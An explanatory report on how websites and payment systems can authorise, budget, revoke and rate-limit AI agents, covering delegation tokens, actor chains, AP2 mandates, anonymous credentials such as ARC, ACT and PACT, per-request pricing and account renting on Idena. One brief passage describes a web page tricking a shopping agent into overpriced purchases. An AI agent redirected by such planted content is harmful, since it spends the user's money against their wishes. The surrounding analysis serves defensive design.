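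The agent never sees the card number, and the payment provider enforces the budget. South and colleagues warn against typing card details into an agent's instructions and asking it to keep to a budget, because the limit then depends on the model following those instructions and resisting attacks.

If Ana later finds a charge she doesn't recognise, the receipt leads to the delegation token, which identifies the agent and leads back to her own login. These linked records form an accountability chain with only one agent.

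### When the agent hires another agent

The party agent now tries to pass the cake order to a specialist agent. Ana's delegation token contains the hash of the party agent's ID token, so the specialist agent cannot use it. Ana could sign a second token, but that would interrupt her each time one agent passed a task to another.

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues offers a way to avoid the interruption. The party agent passes an access token to the cake agent, which takes it to the authorisation server and asks for a token that the bakery will accept. The original token can include a "may_act" field that lists who is allowed to act for Ana. If the server approves the exchange, it can issue a token like this:

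```
{
  "sub": "Ana",
  "aud": "bakery",
  "scope": "order-cake",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cake-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "party-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies Ana, the person the agents act for, and "aud" identifies the bakery, the intended recipient. The outer "act" field identifies the agent acting now, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. If the cake agent hired a delivery agent, the server would add a new outer "act" field for the delivery agent and nest the existing ones inside it.

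This record is less useful as a safeguard than it looks. The standard requires the bakery to decide using the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". Even if the party agent had sent the bakery fake orders before, the bakery would not be allowed to refuse this one on the grounds that the inner field names that agent. The authorisation server also decides whether to record the actors at all.

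Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also point out that the standard allows a nested chain but has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating it over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees. Showing the whole chain helps an investigation but could reveal to the bakery which other companies' agents Ana uses.

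### Passing on less authority

An agent should not be able to give another agent more authority than it has. For the cake agent, this means:

authority received = authority the party agent has ∩ authority it tries to pass on

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. If the party agent may spend $100 at three shops until Friday, it can let the cake agent spend $40 at one of them until Thursday. If it tries to pass on permission to book a hotel, the cake agent receives nothing, because Ana never gave that permission.

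The token exchange standard supports narrower tokens but does not guarantee them. The authorisation server sets the new token's scope under its own policy, and a badly configured server could issue a token that is too broad.

Agents at different companies may not share an authorisation server or use the same permission format. South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and describes the user's limits in ordinary language. Bob replies with its structured interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice approves the interpretation, and the system logs it.

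This gives an auditor something precise to compare with Bob's actions. But Bob is interpreting its own limits, and if Alice approves them, no person has checked the translation. The approach is safer when Bob's company also enforces those limits with ordinary access controls, although the user then has to trust that company.

A principal could also forbid an agent from hiring others. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule in its design for controlling payments. The rule suits a small task with an obvious supplier, but it would prevent the party agent from using the cake specialist.

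### Revoking a chain

If Ana changes her mind, she can revoke the party agent's permission, but the cake agent may still hold a working token. Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging one token for another does not closely link the two. A server may pass Ana's revocation on to the new token, but the standard does not require it to.

Suppose the cake agent received a one-hour token at 11:50 and Ana revokes the party agent's permission at noon. If the server doesn't cancel the cake agent's token, that agent can keep ordering until 12:50. The standard also lets servers issue a refresh token to an agent that needs access after the original credential has stopped working, which could extend the cake agent's access past 12:50.

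Short token lifetimes limit the damage. The standard's examples include a one-minute token and a one-hour token. With one-minute tokens, the cake agent would lose access by 12:01 if the server refused to renew them. But the server would have to handle up to sixty times as many token requests as with one-hour tokens, and an interruption of more than a minute would stop an honest agent's work.

The bakery could instead ask a status server about every token, or keep a recent list of revoked tokens. Blackburn and colleagues would let the risk decide. A small payment to a known supplier could rely on a stored list, as long as

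current time − time of the list ≤ maximum permitted age

A large payment to a new supplier would require a live check. If the bakery accepts revocation lists up to ten minutes old, it could accept a token that Ana revoked nine minutes earlier. None of these methods reverses an order the bakery has already baked.

### Ten agents and one $100 limit

Narrowing each agent's authority does not protect a total. Suppose the party agent hires ten specialists and gives each a token with a $100 limit. No specialist has more authority than the party agent, and every signature is valid, but together:

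10 agents × $100 = $1,000

If each specialist then hires ten more on the same terms, those 100 agents alone could spend $10,000. Limits on actions multiply the same way. If Ana let an agent post on a forum five times a day, ten helpers with copies of her permission could together post fifty times a day.

| How the party agent shares $100 | Most that ten specialists can spend | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
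| Each gets a $100 limit | $1,000 | Spending can exceed Ana's limit |
| Each gets a $10 limit | $100 | No specialist can buy anything that costs $11 |
| All draw on one $100 balance | $100 | Every purchase needs approval from whoever keeps the balance |

Dividing the money is safe and needs no central record, but it wastes part of the allowance. The balloon agent may need only $4 while the cake agent is $30 short. A shared balance avoids this, as long as two agents cannot spend the same money at the same time.

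Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity and payments company ChainIT, address that problem in a design for their own product. Their example is a procurement agent that may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. When it has $5,000 left for the month, it submits two $4,000 requests at once. If the system reads the balance for both requests before subtracting either, it approves both and the agent spends $8,000.

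The remedy is atomic reservation, in which the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. It handles competing requests one at a time and accepts each only if:

money spent + money reserved + new request ≤ limit

The agent has already spent $20,000. The first request brings the total to $24,000, so the system reserves the money. The second would bring the total to $28,000, so the system refuses it.

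After reserving the money, the system issues a credential that works once, lasts for seconds or minutes and covers one exact transaction. It ties the credential to the transaction with a hash of the payee, amount, currency and other details. Immediately before submitting the payment, the payment software recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the bank account in the meantime, the hashes won't match and the payment stops. If the connection fails during submission, the software must check whether the payment went through before trying again, because a blind retry could pay twice.

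The paper describes a design but reports no tests of it. Its procurement agent isn't allowed to hire other agents, so the example covers simultaneous requests rather than a chain. The same method would work for Ana's ten specialists if every token pointed to the same $100 balance. If the server opened a new balance for each specialist, the possible total would again be $1,000.

Someone also has to keep track of the balance. A forum can count posts itself because it receives them all. Ana's $100 covers three shops, and none of them can see what her agents spend at the other two, so her payment provider or digital wallet has to keep the count. That service will see every purchase, and her agents can't buy anything while it is offline. This may be acceptable for payments, since a bank or card company usually sees them anyway, but counting everything a person's agents post on every website would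 be far more intrusive.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have gone further than most websites in specifying what the person behind an agent has approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses mandates, which are signed records of a buyer's permission. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In the launch version, a buyer who was present approved an intent mandate when asking for an item and a cart mandate for the final basket. There was also a payment mandate.

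The current version of AP2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, has two main kinds of mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers how the buyer pays. Each comes with a receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. If the bakery charges Ana for a wedding cake, she can show that her mandate was for a birthday cake. A card network or bank still has to move the money, because AP2 doesn't.

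Blackburn and colleagues describe Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants, which makes it closer to the signed requests of Web Bot Auth than to a mandate. A shop could use Visa's protocol to recognise the agent and AP2 to establish what the buyer approved. A third protocol, OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, standardises the checkout.

A mandate on its own doesn't prevent double spending. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds single-use enforcement to AP2, so an attacker cannot reuse a mandate or exploit simultaneous requests. A limit covering several purchases still needs a shared balance.

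### Many drafts, few finished standards

OAuth, OpenID Connect and token exchange are finished standards with years of use behind them. The additions for agents are mostly proposals. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, several groups are working on overlapping parts of the problem:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across several kinds of token. It would also let a service see what type of actor it is dealing with.
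- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines existing OAuth extensions into one framework that covers identity across organisations, evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents.
- The proposal by Prasad and colleagues, whose authors work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, would standardise the chain itself.

All three are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. One of them, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, has already lapsed. It would have required the consent page to name the specific agent, so that Ana approved "the party agent" rather than just the company that runs it. The idea is sensible, and other drafts may still include it.

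The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, whose core specification defines an end user as a "human participant", so South and colleagues' agent ID token would be an addition to the standard. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has taken on the core specification work for AP2, according to AP2's documentation. The July 2025 authentication guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover how strongly a login ties an action to a person, and Blackburn and colleagues rely on them for approvals that a human has to give.

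South and colleagues report that early prototypes concentrate on logins and basic permissions and do little to identify individual agents. Many require a one-time approval in a browser window, which may become impractical when an agent uses dozens of tools. The researchers acknowledge that developers may find their own plan too complicated, that small companies may prefer something improvised, and that relying on OpenID Connect could strengthen the large firms that already run most logins. They answer that an imperfect system would still improve security now and could be refined later. That argument is fair for purchases, where the alternative may be giving an agent a card number, but weaker for a forum that currently requires only an email address.

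### What a valid token leaves open

A valid delegation token shows that an account holder gave an agent permission, but not that the holder has only one account. South and colleagues allow something as simple as an email address to establish the user's identity, so someone with ten addresses could register ten times and sign ten valid tokens that appear to come from different people. To prevent this, a service would also need a personhood credential or another check for duplicates. South and colleagues suggest combining personhood credentials with delegation tokens.

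Permission also doesn't by itself limit how much an agent posts. In the forum where 100 members' agents wrote half the posts, each of those members could have signed a token allowing 500 posts a day. The forum would know exactly who had authorised the posts, but it could reduce the volume only by setting its own limit.

The token also doesn't show that the agent understood the request. Suppose Ana asks for a cake without nuts and the cake agent orders one made with almond flour. The price is under $40, the bakery is on her list and the order arrives before Thursday, so every check succeeds. She could make "nut-free" a machine-readable condition, but the bakery would have to label its cakes in a form the software could check, and she would have to think of it in advance.

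A hijacked agent also keeps its valid tokens. If a web page tricks the party agent into buying overpriced balloons from a shop on Ana's list, the shop will see her genuine permission and no sign of the trick. Ana can lose at most what remains of her $100, provided that all her agents draw on one balance.

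## Limiting use without counting people

A pizzeria that wants to keep its website running has to limit how many requests reach it. Pooled quotas and delegation tokens require the person behind each agent to enrol, log in or sign something. Supporters of a fifth response doubt that most websites need to know about that person. They propose that each visitor prove it is within a limit, without revealing who it is or whether a human is present.

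Cloudflare argued in April 2026 that learning a visitor is human doesn't tell website owners what they want to know: whether a request is part of an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, and whether someone is gaming their adverts. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) likewise argues that bots do harm because they operate beyond human scale, so a website only needs to know that every visitor is within its rate limit.

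That is plausible for a pizzeria or a search engine. It doesn't help a dating site, where a single undisclosed message causes the harm, or a poll, which needs one vote per person.

The limit still has to depend on something scarce, or an attacker could keep returning as a new visitor. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and even free accounts that take some work to maintain. This standard is lower than uniqueness, because one person may have two phone numbers as long as nobody can cheaply get ten thousand. Phone numbers may fail even that test. Cambridge researchers found UK text-message verifications priced at ten cents each, so ten thousand would cost about $1,000.

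### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes access control as a trilemma in which a system's designers have to "pick two" of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

| Combination | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can return under a new account |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | The user must register, and a third party learns where they go |
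| Anonymous and accountable | None in wide use | Someone has to set the rules and enforce them |

The closest precedent Cloudflare can find for the last combination is the certificate system that lets browsers recognise genuine websites. The companies that issue certificates must follow rules, public logs expose their mistakes, and they face consequences when they fail. But this system holds websites accountable, and no equivalent exists for visitors.

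Cloudflare supports the trilemma with examples rather than a proof, and much depends on what "accountable" means. Anonymity is hard to keep if police must be able to find the person responsible, but visitors can stay anonymous if misbehaving only loses them access, provided that a fresh start is hard to get. Cloudflare also insists that the open web must stay decentralised. It therefore favours designs that offer a modest version of all three, in which many organisations can vouch for visitors, none can trace them, and bad behaviour uses up a visitor's allowance. Cloudflare admits that it does not yet fully know how to build this.

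### How a Privacy Pass token works

Privacy Pass is the oldest of these designs. Its developers created it in 2018 so that people using Tor would face fewer of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla. A visitor who solved one puzzle received tokens to use on later visits. Cloudflare now handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

Cloudflare explains how the same method could limit agents. Suppose Ana's AI platform acts as the attester, which vouches for its customers, and allows each of them 100 tokens an hour. Her agent gets and spends a token like this:

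1. Ana logs in to the platform, which confirms that she has some of her allowance left.
2. The agent's software picks a random 32-byte string, *k*, which serves as the nullifier.
3. It disguises *k* with a second random number, a step called blinding, and sends the result to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the disguised value without seeing *k*.
5. The software removes the disguise, which leaves σ, a valid signature on *k*. The token is the pair (*k*, σ).
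6. The agent sends (*k*, σ) to the pizzeria with its request.
7. The pizzeria checks σ with the issuer's public key and checks that *k* is fresh, meaning that it has never seen this *k* before. It then records *k* and answers the request.

A toy version of one signature method, RSA, shows why the issuer can't recognise the token later. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, which only the issuer knows to do. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number. If *r* is the second random number, then:

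value sent = k × r³

value returned = (k × r³)⁷ = k⁷ × r

σ = value returned ÷ r = k⁷

With *k* = 5 and *r* = 2, the software calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28. The software divides this by 2 to get σ = 14, and the pizzeria can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28. Other choices of *k* and *r* would have produced the same 7, so its records don't show who received the token (5, 14). Real keys are 2,048 bits long.

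The token hides Ana from the pizzeria and the issuer, but not from her AI platform if the agent runs on the platform's servers, since the platform can see where its agents go.

One of the three faults Cloudflare finds in these tokens is that they use a lot of data. Each token takes 256 bytes in each direction, so an agent that makes 1,000 requests has to exchange about 500 KB just to obtain its tokens.

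They also can't set a separate limit for each website. Ana's 100 tokens have to cover the whole web. Her agent can't safely spend the same token at both the pizzeria and the forum, because both sites would receive the same *k* and could link the visits.

Nobody can cancel a token after the issuer has signed it. If an agent attacks the pizzeria with its second request, the pizzeria can refuse that request, but the agent still has 98 tokens left.

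### A balance the website cannot see

Two newer schemes replace the stack of tokens with a single credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) give the credential a hidden balance. Suppose the pizzeria issues Ana's agent a credential that contains a nullifier *k* and a counter *C*, which starts at 12. For each request:

1. The agent reveals *k* and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine and that *C* is high enough.
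2. The pizzeria checks the proof and checks that *k* is fresh.
3. The pizzeria subtracts the cost of the request from the hidden counter and issues a new credential with a new nullifier.

The cryptography lets the pizzeria subtract from a balance it can't see. If it could see the balance, it would recognise the visitor who left with 11 credits when somebody came back with 11. To prove that the balance isn't negative, the agent shows that it can write the balance in binary, in this case 12 = 8 + 4 + 0 + 0, without revealing the digits. A negative number can't be written as such a sum.

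The pizzeria can deduct different numbers of credits for different behaviour. It might deduct one credit for opening the menu and five for a failed login. If it is confident that a request is part of an attack, it can refuse to issue the next credential, which ends the agent's access.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) instead let the holder make up to *N* requests at each website. In simplified form, each request carries a tag:

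tag = f(credential secret, website, i), where i runs from 1 to N

With *N* = 100, Ana's agent can make 100 requests each to the pizzeria and the forum. A 101st request at either would have to reuse a value of *i*, and the website would recognise the repeated tag. The two websites can't match their tags with each other. The agent can also send many requests at once, whereas with ACT it has to wait for a new credential after each one. But nobody can revoke an ARC credential, and a limit at each website doesn't limit the total, so an agent that visited 1,000 websites could make 100,000 requests.

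In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger treats the waiting that ACT requires as an advantage, because it stops an agent from using one credential for many simultaneous requests. He also prefers ACT for its revocation and because it allows different limits for different users. He reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it as a way to limit AI agents.

Cloudflare expects agents to need features of both schemes. In its design, an agent has an ARC credential with *N* = 1, which admits it to each website once. Ana's agent uses its one admission to the pizzeria on its first visit and receives an ACT credential, which the pizzeria can reduce or withdraw depending on the agent's behavior. If the agent loses the ACT credential through misconduct, it can't get another by presenting the ARC credential again. The forum keeps a separate balance for the agent, so misconduct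 at the pizzeria doesn't affect it. Cloudflare also considered pairing ARC with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, but then one website's refusal would have shut the agent out everywhere.

This combination suits an agent running errands at a few websites better than one that must quickly fetch thousands of pages from a single site. It also takes considerable resources. The table shows totals from Cloudflare's measurements for 1,000 requests, including issuing whatever the agent presents. VOPRF is a variant of Privacy Pass that uses a different kind of cryptography.

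| Scheme | Server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 0.29 MB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB |

ARC and ACT both use more resources than VOPRF tokens, and ACT sends more data than the RSA tokens whose size Cloudflare complained about. The reason to use ARC or ACT is therefore the control they give websites. However, both schemes currently require whoever checks a credential to have the issuer's private key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at websites behind Cloudflare.

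### Five platforms, five allowances

All these limits depend on how carefully the attester counts each customer's tokens. An AI platform has some reason to be strict, because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that hands out too many. But each platform counts only the tokens it gives its own customers. Someone with accounts on five platforms can get 500 tokens an hour instead of 100, and because the tokens are unlinkable, the pizzeria can't tell that they went to one person.

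Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, give a general formula. If a malicious user can make *X* requests before losing a credential, and *E* endorsements will each get them a new one, then:

total access = X × E

A pooled quota grows in the same way when a service accepts several personhood issuers, but each issuer at least tries to give a person only one credential. An AI company wants customers and may not mind if one person opens ten accounts with ten email addresses. Ten accounts on each of five platforms would give that person 5,000 tokens an hour.

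Charging for accounts may not help much. If an account cost $20 a month, one that collected 100 tokens an hour for 30 days would get 72,000 tokens at about 0.03 cents each. That is a low price for a scalper, and possibly for a spammer too.

### Private Access Control Tokens

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes the aim as replacing CAPTCHAs and forced logins. The previous December, Trouton (2025) of Google had proposed the idea for discussion in a World Wide Web Consortium group on online fraud.

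PACT separates the organisation that vouches for a visitor from the one that sets the limit. An organisation that vouches is called an Anchor, and Mozilla gives the example of a VPN company. Websites often block VPN users as a group because they share addresses. Yet each of them pays for a subscription, and an attacker would have to pay for one too. With PACT, a visit might go like this:

1. Ana's VPN company gives her browser a few Endorsements, which are single-use tokens.
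2. She visits a news site. Its limits are the job of a Moderator, which may be the site itself or an outside company.
3. Her browser proves that it holds an Endorsement from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, without showing which one.
4. The Moderator accepts the Endorsement and issues a Credential with a starting balance.
5. On later visits, the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether the balance is high enough, and can then raise or lower it.

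Hiding the Anchor matters because an Endorsement from a clinic's website, for example, would reveal that Ana had an account there. Schlesinger and colleagues note that this protection fails if a Moderator trusts only one Anchor, because the Moderator then knows where every Endorsement came from. They also warn that network addresses and the timing of requests can still expose visitors.

Ana's AI agent can carry her Credential. If the agent misbehaves, her balance falls, although the website never learns her name. The Credential doesn't show whether Ana or the agent is browsing, so a website can't use it to treat them differently. To make that distinction possible, an agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, and each website could decide whether to accept them.

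Hiding the Anchor also limits honest visitors. Suppose a Moderator trusts a bank, where an attacker can get one Endorsement, and a free email service, where the attacker can get 1,000. If every Credential starts with 100 requests, the attacker can make about 100,000. To reduce that to about 5,000, the Moderator has to start everyone at five, including the bank's customers, because giving them more would reveal that they used the bank. Mozilla accepts that the weakest Anchor sets the starting balance and relies on Moderators to raise it for visitors who behave well, though a patient attacker can also behave well for a while.

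A Moderator also needs to find out which Anchors are careless, even though it can't see which Anchor vouched for an abusive visitor. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which several servers would combine into an overall score for each Anchor without reading any single report. As of July 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues had not yet written this part of their design.

PACT is still far from use. Its architecture is now called MoLE. Schlesinger and colleagues, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, have two drafts that expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. Before its July 2026 meeting, the IETF had set up a mailing list for MoLE but no working group. ARC is further along. Slides from the IETF (2026) show that the Privacy Pass working group had adopted it by May, while ACT was still its authors' own proposal. The PACT partners have not announced a deployment date,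 and Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

### Vetted bots without names

The same mechanism could serve crawlers and other bots that don't act for a particular visitor. Web Bot Auth tells a website whose bot is calling, so the site could admit a large search engine's crawler and refuse a new competitor's. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) aims to avoid making such discrimination easy by letting a website learn that a bot has passed some organisation's checks but not which bot it is.

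The bot's operator first registers with an Anchor, which applies its own policy. It might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The Anchor then signs an Endorsement, and the bot gives each Moderator a zero-knowledge proof that it has one. The proof includes a nullifier:

nullifier = f(Endorsement, Moderator's domain name, time window)

A bot that returns within the same period produces the same nullifier, so it can't use one Endorsement to collect a second Credential. It can use the Endorsement at other websites, where the nullifier is different. Rescorla and Barnes note that the corresponding mechanism in MoLE does not appear to include the Moderator's identity, and leaving it out could prevent this reuse.

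In the basic version, the website learns which Anchor vouched for each bot, so it could allow more requests from bots whose Anchor specialises in heavy traffic. It can't give two bots from the same Anchor different limits, because it can't tell them apart.

This also rules out some common defences. A website can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot has done. If it complains to the Anchor about an attack, the Anchor can't trace the Endorsement to the culprit, since the scheme hides that link from the Anchor too. Two bots that visit different websites can also lend each other their unused allowances. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses in exchange for anonymity, and suggest that websites keep using other evidence, such as network addresses. They describe their draft as a work in progress that has not yet had significant security analysis.

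### The case against access tokens

Anything that gets a visitor past a barrier has resale value. A dealer could get Endorsements by opening accounts with many Anchors, or buy unneeded ones from other people, and sell them to people who run bots. A website couldn't tell a bought Endorsement from any other.

PACT's defence is to limit how much access each Endorsement gives. If one sells for ten cents and brings a starting balance of five requests, each request costs the buyer two cents. Copying a million pages would then cost $20,000, which should discourage many scrapers. But two cents a request would hardly deter someone hoping to resell a concert ticket for a $200 profit.

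If such a market grew, Anchors would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence, and the most convenient source is a security chip in the user's phone. Mozilla describes two earlier systems that relied on device attestation. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have vouched for a visitor's device, operating system and browser. Websites could then have accepted only approved browsers, which would have made it nearly impossible to launch a new one. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, protect privacy better but still require a device whose manufacturer controls what software it can run.

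Cloudflare acknowledges that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token that now means "solved a CAPTCHA" might later mean "has an Apple or Google account". Mozilla responds that PACT accepts many kinds of scarcity and lets each Moderator choose its Anchors. This makes hardware checks unnecessary, but a Moderator could still require them by trusting only Anchors that check hardware. Cloudflare's view that the work should stop in that case is a policy position that the protocol itself would not enforce.

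Tokens could also become compulsory without anyone deciding to require them. Suppose 900 of a website's 1,000 visitors are honest, 100 are abusive, and nobody has a token. A visitor without one then has a 10% chance of being abusive. If 80% of the honest visitors get tokens and none of the abusive ones do, 180 honest visitors and 100 abusive ones are left without tokens, so the chance rises to 36%. If 95% of the honest visitors get tokens, it rises to 69%. At each stage, the website has a sensible reason to treat visitors without tokens more harshly. Those visitors may include people with unusual browsers, archivists and security researchers whose scanning software has no account anywhere.

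Mozilla replies that visitors without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. But Mozilla also says that AI has made CAPTCHAs ineffective, and websites may not keep an ineffective alternative for long. Cloudflare argues more convincingly that websites already restrict access by blocking VPNs, fingerprinting browsers and demanding logins, so refusing to build anonymous tokens would not keep the web open.

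Whether a few companies end up controlling access depends on which Anchors and Moderators websites choose. MoLE removes one technical cause of concentration, since anyone can check an Endorsement without the Anchor's secret key. But Schlesinger and colleagues concede that large Moderators have an advantage because they see more of each visitor's behaviour, and a limit shared across more websites restricts an attacker more. A small website may reasonably choose Cloudflare as its Moderator, and if enough do, Cloudflare's choice of Anchors will matter more than anyone else's.

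### Charging for each request

A service can also limit use by charging for it. With x402, the payment protocol that AgentKit extends, the website answers a request with "402 Payment Required" and a price. The agent resends the request with a signed payment from its wallet, and the website checks the payment before sending the page. Because software handles the whole exchange, the price can be a fraction of a cent.

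If the forum charged one cent per post, a member who posted five times a day would pay five cents, and a member whose agent posted 500 times would pay $5. Spreading those 500 posts over 100 accounts would save nothing, so a flat price withstands Sybil attacks without any check on who is paying. None of the credential schemes can do that. But a flat price is less private than those schemes, because websites that receive payments from the same wallet can link the visits.

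The difficulty is choosing the price. Abuse remains worthwhile as long as:

gain from each action > price of each action

A company that earns two cents from each advert it posts will keep posting if the fee is one cent per post. A three-cent fee would stop it, but would not stop spam that earns a dollar a post, and a member who posts five times a day would owe about $55 a year. Many people would rather leave than pay that, and those with the least money would probably leave first.

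Prices work better where payment can increase the supply. If agents want more searches, Exa can use their money to run more servers. A concert hall can't add seats, which is why World objects that a buyer with enough money can still take everything scarce. Suppose a hall sells 500 tickets at $100 each and fans will pay a reseller $300. A reseller who bought all 500 could make $100,000, and a one-cent charge per request would add only a few dollars to the cost. To remove that profit, the hall would have to charge close to $300 itself, which would exclude the fans for whom it had kept the price low.

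The hall could instead charge a buyer more for each additional ticket, with the first at $100 and the fifth at $300. A scalper would then buy one ticket with each of 500 wallets, so the hall would again need a way to count people.

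## Whether credentials can be kept from being lent or sold

If the concert hall counts verified people instead of wallets, the scalper can offer strangers a few dollars each to let his agents buy tickets in their names. Opinions differ on how much this matters. A World Foundation engineer told DefiLlama that charging for access and verifying people together stop swarms of agents from hoarding tickets, however much they are willing to pay. Porcelli expects some people to rent out their tokens and tries only to limit how much each person can sell. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) argue in *Compressed to 0* that paying people to prove they are unique also gives others a reason to take control of those people.

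### Two permissions that look the same

Suppose Ana authorises her own agent to buy concert tickets by signing a delegation token that names the agent, allows four tickets and expires on Friday. If a stranger paid her $10 to authorise his agent instead, she would sign a token with the same terms. The hall would admit either agent, because both tokens carry Ana's genuine signature and trace back to a real person with an unused allowance. The two cases differ in who directs the agent and who gets the tickets. Ana and the stranger settle that privately, so better cryptography can't reveal it.

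The hall could ask Ana to declare that the agent is hers, but someone who takes $10 to sign one statement will probably sign this one too. Checking the agent's operator doesn't help either, since Ana and the stranger may use the same AI company. Some people, such as a man whose daughter handles his bookings, also have good reasons to authorise an agent they don't run. The proof is still valid if a violent partner forces Ana to sign.

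Porcelli concedes that his own design cannot distinguish a rented token from a delegated one.

### Authentication farms

Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "authentication farms" might emerge, in which people pass a personhood check and then hand the account to an AI system. They compare this to paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. They expect farms wherever one credential can open unlimited accounts. Limiting the number of accounts per credential doesn't rule out farms, but it forces a farm to recruit another person each time someone reaches the limit.

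Lending or selling an account used to take some work. The seller had to hand over a password, and the service might notice a login from a new device in another country. The buyer could lock the seller out by changing the password, or the seller could reset it after taking the money. If the secret key never left the seller's phone, the buyer also needed the phone, or needed the seller to be available at every login.

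Open delegation removes most of the work of lending or selling a credential. With World's AgentKit, a seller only has to register the buyer's wallet once, and the buyer's agent then looks the same as an honest user's agent. A seller can also use a delegation token to rent out a credential, with limits on use, an end date and a way to cancel if the buyer doesn't pay.

Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how a voter could make a similar arrangement without delegation. She could lock her key inside sealed hardware that signs ballots for only one candidate, then sell that commitment. Cryptographers have responded with "proofs of complete knowledge", which show that someone has unrestricted use of a key, but not that this is the person who enrolled. A service that accepts narrowly limited delegation also deliberately permits much of what the proof would rule out.

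### Paid account holders on Idena

The best evidence of large-scale renting comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each verified person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to be online at the same time and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Bots then couldn't solve the puzzles, and few people were quick enough to maintain more than one account.

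Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, which anyone with the secret key could withdraw by closing the account. A buyer could never be sure that the seller hadn't kept a copy of the key. The account also lost its verified status if nobody kept solving the puzzles.

According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these measures discouraged sales, so operators began to rent people instead, controlling the keys themselves and paying participants in local currency to solve the puzzles. In December 2020, one Russian operator said he had found more than 500 people willing to take part. The median reward for a session was $14, for about 15 minutes of work including preparation. Median hourly wages were about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked, so an operator could pay well above the local rate and still keep most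 of the reward.

In March 2021 Idena let accounts delegate openly to a pool. Its community hoped to bring hidden pools into view and to spare participants from sharing their keys. The change also made pools cheaper to run, because an operator now needed one server for the whole pool instead of one per account:

cost before = accounts × (puzzle time + server)

cost after = accounts × puzzle time + server

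Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the Idena network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. Some of the shift may be operators declaring pools they had previously hidden. But the number of independent accounts stayed fairly level while the network grew, which suggests that most new accounts went to pools. Idena users delegated to human operators, not AI agents, but the case shows how making delegation easier can also help people who rent accounts in bulk.

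To find out who controlled the pools, the researchers examined by hand all 31 that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same moment and sent their earnings to one place, both signs that an operator held the keys. Nearly every pool showed both. Money transfers linked some pools to each other, so the researchers counted 23 separate operators. In May 2022 they controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest operators controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

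The transactions are good evidence of who controlled the accounts, but not of what the account holders understood or earned. Operators who controlled about 14% of all accounts admitted to paying participants. For the other operators, the researchers rely partly on the absence of complaints, lawsuits or advertising. They would expect to see these if customers had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts. One of the three authors founded Idena, and another holds its tokens. The researchers didn't examine 84 medium-sized pools, so the true share may be higher than 40%.

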